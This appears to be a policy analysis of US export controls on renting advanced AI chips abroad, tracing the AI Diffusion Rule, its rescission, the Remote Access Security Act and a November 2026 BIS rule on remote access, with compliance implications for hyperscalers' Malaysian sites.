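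But the rule expressly allowed renting chips for inference, and BIS said it would restrict this only if it also restricted inference on computers inside the United States. Training below the threshold was also allowed. A Chinese company could therefore have kept renting thousands of chips in Malaysia or Japan, as long as it was not a military or intelligence body and did not use them for other prohibited purposes. The definition of a controlled model also excluded models whose developers publish their parameters, as many Chinese developers do. Most of the leases described earlier could probably have continued under these customer rules, though the chip limits might have made some harder to supply.

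A hyperscaler would still have had to know its customers well enough to enforce the bans. The rule required it to conduct ongoing "end user due diligence" and keep records for five years, which BIS could demand to see. Twice a year, the company would have reported the type and number of chips at its foreign facilities, but not who was using them. The October 2024 program had required every applicant to submit a customer list. The Diffusion Rule dropped that requirement for universal validated end users but kept it for national ones, so a hyperscaler with universal status would have told the US government less about its customers than a Malaysian competitor with national status.

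BIS also warned cloud providers generally that they could be liable for aiding a violation if they helped a customer from outside the top tier train a controlled model and the customer then took the trained parameters abroad without a license. It advised providers to ask about the customer's plans first. The guidance did not change the 2009 opinion that a cloud provider was not the exporter of its customer's results, but a provider that did not ask now risked liability.

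### Caps, screening and the companies' interests

The companies all disliked the caps but agreed on little else. Oracle attacked the whole approach, three months after announcing a $6.5 billion cloud investment in Malaysia. In a blog post in January 2025, before BIS published the rule, executive vice president Ken Glueck argued that it would regulate the commercial cloud as never before and hand foreign markets to Chinese competitors. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule misguided and said it would restrict technology already common in gaming computers. Nvidia sells to nearly all data center operators, so worldwide licensing threatened its sales no matter which companies won the cloud market.

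Microsoft took a narrower position. In February 2025, its president, Brad Smith, urged the Trump administration to remove the quantity limits on middle-tier countries but keep the security standards. He warned that customers who could not count on American supply would turn to China. The standards were easier for Microsoft to meet than for a new competitor, because Microsoft already ran cloud services for the US government at the FedRAMP High level.

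Supporters responded mainly to criticism of the caps. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for identity checks, argued that China could not quickly replace American chips abroad because it could not make enough for itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers, endorsed the rule in April 2025 but asked for changes. It wanted to let trusted middle-tier countries get more chips through agreements with Washington. It also wanted a lower threshold for the small-order exception, since smugglers could split purchases into batches of fewer than 1,700 H100s.

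The critics had the stronger argument about whether caps are a good way to control customers. A cap counts a chip serving a Malaysian hospital the same as one serving ByteDance. It can slow the construction of very large clusters in places where US officials worry about theft or diversion, which was BIS's stated purpose, but it doesn't identify who is using them. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia would have taken up 72% of that country's allocation for individual licenses even if each chip were rated no higher than an H100, leaving less for every other Malaysian buyer who needed a license.

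Removing the caps gives companies less reason to accept the conditions, since exemption from the caps was much of what they gained in return. But the license requirement would still give them a reason to seek approval. Washington could have approved unlimited quantities for operators that screened their customers, which is close to what Smith proposed.

The objections to screening itself were weaker. BIS expected the whole rule to generate only 800 additional submissions. That figure excludes the far larger cost of securing buildings and vetting staff, but most of that cost comes from the security standards. A hyperscaler that already negotiates contracts with its largest customers could check where they are headquartered at little cost. The rule's ban on training for customers from friendly countries was a harder problem, because it gave a Polish or Swiss laboratory a good reason to avoid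 American clouds.

### Foreign governments

Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. On the day BIS released the rule, the European Commission expressed concern about the restrictions on the other 17 and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally left in the middle tier, also objected. The division was hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, where a company can serve Polish customers from Germany but might need a different authorization to build the same data center in Warsaw.

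The objection was more about Poland's tier and the size of its allocation than about customer checks. Security assurances could have doubled the allocation, but they would not have moved Poland into the top tier, and the rule had no procedure for moving a country up.

### Rescission, and the deals that followed

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply it, and the department promised a replacement, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). The earlier rules stayed in force, including the October 2024 program and the licensing of chips for China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries.

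BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* says they cover Huawei's Ascend chips, checks that companies can make to prevent diversion, and existing restrictions on certain users and uses. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reported that BIS now regarded access to advanced computing, including through the cloud, as a possible red flag, and that a company had to either resolve the red flag or seek a license. The guidance did not create a general duty to identify customers.

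The administration then negotiated such deals country by country. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus. The two governments said they would jointly regulate access to its computing power and reserve it for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The Emirates also promised to align their national security rules more closely with US rules, including protections against diversion.

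In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, which its announcement did not detail. Even if each GB300 is counted as only one H100, a less powerful chip, each approval came to 70% of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country in individual licenses over three years. Microsoft also received licenses in 2025 to ship chips to its own data centers in the Emirates, subject to security conditions.

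These deals show that Gulf governments and companies would accept conditions in exchange for large numbers of chips, which supports Microsoft's view that the caps were unnecessary. It is harder to judge how well the deals screen customers, because the conditions in an individual license are normally confidential, whereas anyone could read what the Diffusion Rule required a validated end user to check and report. A promise to regulate access jointly could mean careful checks on every large tenant or very little checking at all.

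The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This removed the controls on trained models and replaced the universal chip license requirement with a narrower one for five countries, including Malaysia. The narrower requirement applies alongside the older controls.

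Two pieces survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is a license exception for companies that develop, make or store chips. The other, which matters more for data centers, keeps advanced chips made abroad with American technology under US export law wherever they are going, so BIS can still attach conditions to them.

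## Licensing remote access itself

Conditions attached to chip approvals bind only companies that need approval. The more direct option was to require a license for large rentals of computing power. Congress considered this first, but BIS adopted the requirement before Congress had finished legislating.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS license exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. As Latham & Watkins explain, the bill covers a foreign person who reaches an item subject to US export law "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", but only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would cover negligent as well as deliberate access.

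The bill contains no controls of its own, so BIS would still have to decide which items, customers and uses need a license. The Senate version, S. 3519, suggests what its sponsors have in mind. It specifically includes access for training AI models that could help someone design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction, and models capable of offensive cyber operations or of surveillance that would undermine human rights.

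The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Two senators from each party are behind S. 3519. Moolenaar argued that American chips in data centers outside China were fueling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced S. 3519 with Ron Wyden, said that when bad actors train models this way, "the Bureau of Industry and Security has no authority to require a license."

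Industry's main worry is the breadth of the new power. Latham & Watkins notes that it would extend to a wide range of items under export law, so BIS could use it for much more than AI chips. The firm also advises companies to plan for losing cloud access while a license application is pending. The criticism that the power is too broad is fair, but Congress could easily fix this by limiting it to advanced chips, and the sponsors would still get everything they say they want.

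The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. When BIS issued its own rule in mid-November 2026, Tang reported only that the House had passed the bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced.

### Three partial steps by BIS

Meanwhile, BIS had addressed remote access indirectly. In May 2025 it warned suppliers that they might need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew both that the provider would train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few suppliers would know both, and the warning didn't cover ordinary commercial models.

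The second step, in January 2026, attached remote-access conditions to a looser export policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. In return, the buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The application must also list remote users who are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. The 2024 proposal did not require US cloud providers to submit such a list. But the 2026 conditions apply to chips going to China and Macau, so they add no obligations for an American company's data center in Malaysia.

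The third step settled a confusion that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies into a section that BIS then stopped enforcing, and exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did, but added that bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. The guidance dealt with buying chips, and renting them stayed outside the rules for another six months.

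### How the November 2026 rule works

The new rule covers the hardware behind the rental. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that a data center will use those chips to supply a "significant" volume of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. (The text writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules wrote "artificial intelligence", because of a recent executive order. The technology is the same.)

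"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. To convert that into chips:

number of chips > 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of one chip

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the control starts at 758 chips. Nvidia's GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity, which gives it a TPP of 60,000, so the control starts at 201 chips. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72, and three full racks exceed the threshold. The 6,000 GB300s that Tencent is to use in Indonesia total 360 million TPP, or 30 times the threshold. INF Tech's roughly 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, the smallest of the leases described earlier, would total about three times the threshold even if each had only the H100's TPP.

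The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long it can use them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A company renting 757 H100s, one below the threshold, would use that many chip-hours in about five months. It could therefore train a strong model of the 2024 generation without crossing the threshold, but it could not keep up with developers who use tens of thousands of newer chips.

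Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer across such facilities. Cloud regions often work roughly like this, so the hyperscalers will have to decide which of their sites count together.

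It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the control as covering computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a data center could lease 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license, but if it applies to them combined, the data center would need a license after the first 757 chips. A cautious operator will assume the limit is combined until BIS clarifies the point.

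The rest of the control depends on who the customer is, what the supplier knows and what the chips are for.

The 2023 headquarters test now applies to large tenants as well as buyers. Alibaba's Singapore unit therefore counts as Chinese, which it would not have on the form prescribed in the 2024 proposal. The rule also covers indirect access, so a tenant cannot avoid it by using a reseller. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau.

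**Knowledge.** The requirement applies only if the exporter knows about the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. Being aware that such use is highly probable counts as knowledge, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out can't claim ignorance. An honest mistake about a well-hidden parent company doesn't count as knowledge.

Anyone who later changes a data center's use in a way that takes it over the threshold needs a license, whether they are the owner, the operator or someone else, and even if they had no part in the original export. This could happen if a data center imported its chips to serve Malaysian banks and then took on a bigger customer in Shenzhen.

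The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products a shopper sees or which video plays next. BIS exempts them because it considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption may be the hardest part of the requirement to enforce, because recommender systems and language models can use the same chips, and the provider generally can't see which one a customer is training. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models.

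Data centers that already supplied this much computing power to such customers before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants next year's chips, but much less so if it already has all the chips it needs.

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, so the rule controls renting chips less strictly than buying them, despite BIS's stated aim of aligning the two. If a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary applies to buy 1,000 H200s for use in Malaysia, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If the subsidiary applies to rent the same chips from someone else, BIS reviews the application without that presumption, and if it rents only 700, it needs no license. The difference has some logic, since an operator can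 still cut off a tenant.

### What a US company owes for a site in Malaysia

Two separate license requirements matter here, and press reports have sometimes run them together.

The first is the control on data centers just described. Neither BIS nor Morrison Foerster mentions an exemption for American companies, so an American hyperscaler that ships chips to Malaysia to lease 5,000 of them to Tencent needs a license, just as a Malaysian operator would.

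Under the second requirement, which addresses the risk of diversion, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual cloud customer is. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if certain reports are filed.

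For a hyperscaler's Malaysian site, the two combine as follows. Other controls, such as those on weapons work and blacklisted companies, still apply.

| What the US company does | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Ships chips to its own site for general use | No, subject to the reports |
| Ships chips knowing that a Chinese group will use more than 12 million TPP | Yes |
| Later leases that much existing capacity to a Chinese group | Yes |
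| Leases 700 H100s to a Chinese group, with no other Chinese customers | No |
| Leases 5,000 H100s to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No |
| Leases 5,000 H100s to a Japanese AI laboratory | No |

Accounts differ on who files the reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, wrote that the American companies themselves must file them every month. The law firm Morrison Foerster places the duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. The two accounts agree when Microsoft ships its own servers to Malaysia, because Microsoft is the exporter. But if a server maker ships straight to Microsoft's site, the server maker would have to report under Morrison Foerster's account. That account is more likely to be right, because the exemption applies to a particular transaction and the firm describes it in the regulation's own terms.

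BIS's summary of the rule refers only to "certain reporting requirements", and neither Stan nor Morrison Foerster describes what must be reported. Reports required for a shipping exemption would most likely cover chips, quantities and destinations. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the reports include cloud customers' names.

This leaves a much narrower duty than the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer. A hyperscaler now has to find out where its large customers are headquartered. It can ignore small customers unless their combined use is large, and it has no general duty to report anyone's training. The government learns a customer's identity mainly when someone applies for a license, so a company that turns away every large Chinese customer may never have to tell BIS who its customers are.

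The new rule goes further than the 2024 proposal in other respects. It lets BIS refuse a license, whereas the proposal required only reports. It also closes the gap for foreign subsidiaries with their own data centers, because the control applies to the chip whichever company in the group owns it. The rule covers foreign operators too, so a Chinese customer can no longer avoid an American provider's checks merely by moving to a foreign cloud that runs on Nvidia chips.

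The November rule relies on a chip being exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover a chip that stays in Virginia. AWS may therefore need a license to serve ByteDance from Malaysia but not from Virginia, even though American officials could monitor that service most easily in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover both cases.

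### Acting without a new law

BIS used its existing powers to require a license for moving a server when the mover knows how it will be used, and it treats a later change of use as an in-country transfer. It did not declare that logging in to a server is an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, this approach "materially narrows" BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn them.

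BIS's legal footing looks solid for new shipments, because export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with the goods. Its case is weaker when a new tenant rents a chip that has been in the same rack, with the same owner, for two years. BIS can argue that its regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. A challenger could respond that the chip's use was always renting out computing power, and could quote Senator McCormick's statement that BIS had no authority here.

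The law firm Morrison Foerster has also questioned BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers, calling them "significant but contestable". Operators that leased out capacity in reliance on the 2009 opinion have good reason to resist any suggestion that they were breaking the rules, especially now that they must apply to BIS for a license.

A court may never settle these questions. The 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review, and companies that depend on export licenses rarely sue the agency that grants them. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the act also let Commerce impose the rule without prior notice and comment. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of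 adding up linked sites as issues for companies to raise.

### Reactions and enforcement

The day after the announcement, two Singaporean ministries said they were talking to affected companies and to US authorities, including about "trusted access" for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' export controls. The request for trusted access makes sense because a Singaporean operator now needs a license to install advanced chips at home, while Google can install the same chips nearby and only has to file reports. Operators in the other four countries have the same grievance. A few days before the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry had said that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", as Tang reported.

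This is fairly good for the hyperscalers. They may lose some large Chinese customers, but they keep easier access to chips than their local competitors in five growing markets.

Those who wanted tighter controls have reason to ask whether Commerce will enforce this one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Tang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". It is not encouraging that the agency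 that must run the licensing system is publicly distancing itself from the design.

BIS's capacity is also a problem, because it has to judge license applications, check who is really behind tenants in dozens of countries, and investigate whether claimed recommender systems really are recommender systems. Shortly before the rule came out, Powers (2026) observed in *Mind the Gap* that Commerce was emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. That is a poor combination for a rule that relies on operators to do most of the checking and leaves them unsure how to count their customers. The high threshold reduces this work, since few tenants rent 758 H100s. BIS also doesn't need to inspect every site if operators believe that one discovered violation could block their next shipment. Commerce has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new license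 requirements for their countries.

Splitting orders is the simplest way around the rule. The provision on linked data centers stops a customer from dividing a cluster among one operator's connected sites, but it does not obviously stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work badly for training a single large model but much better for inference, since each copy of a finished model can run on a small group of chips with little need to communicate with the others. BIS wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is much better suited to restricting training.

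Shell companies are harder to screen. Due diligence should catch a subsidiary like Alibaba's, whose parent is on public record, but a newly formed Singapore company with a local director and money from an undisclosed Chinese backer could pass the same checks. A tenant that wants thousands of chips has to show that it can pay for them. If it has a very large deposit but no products or staff, the operator should ask where the money came from, though it has a financial incentive to accept the answer because it earns revenue from the tenant.
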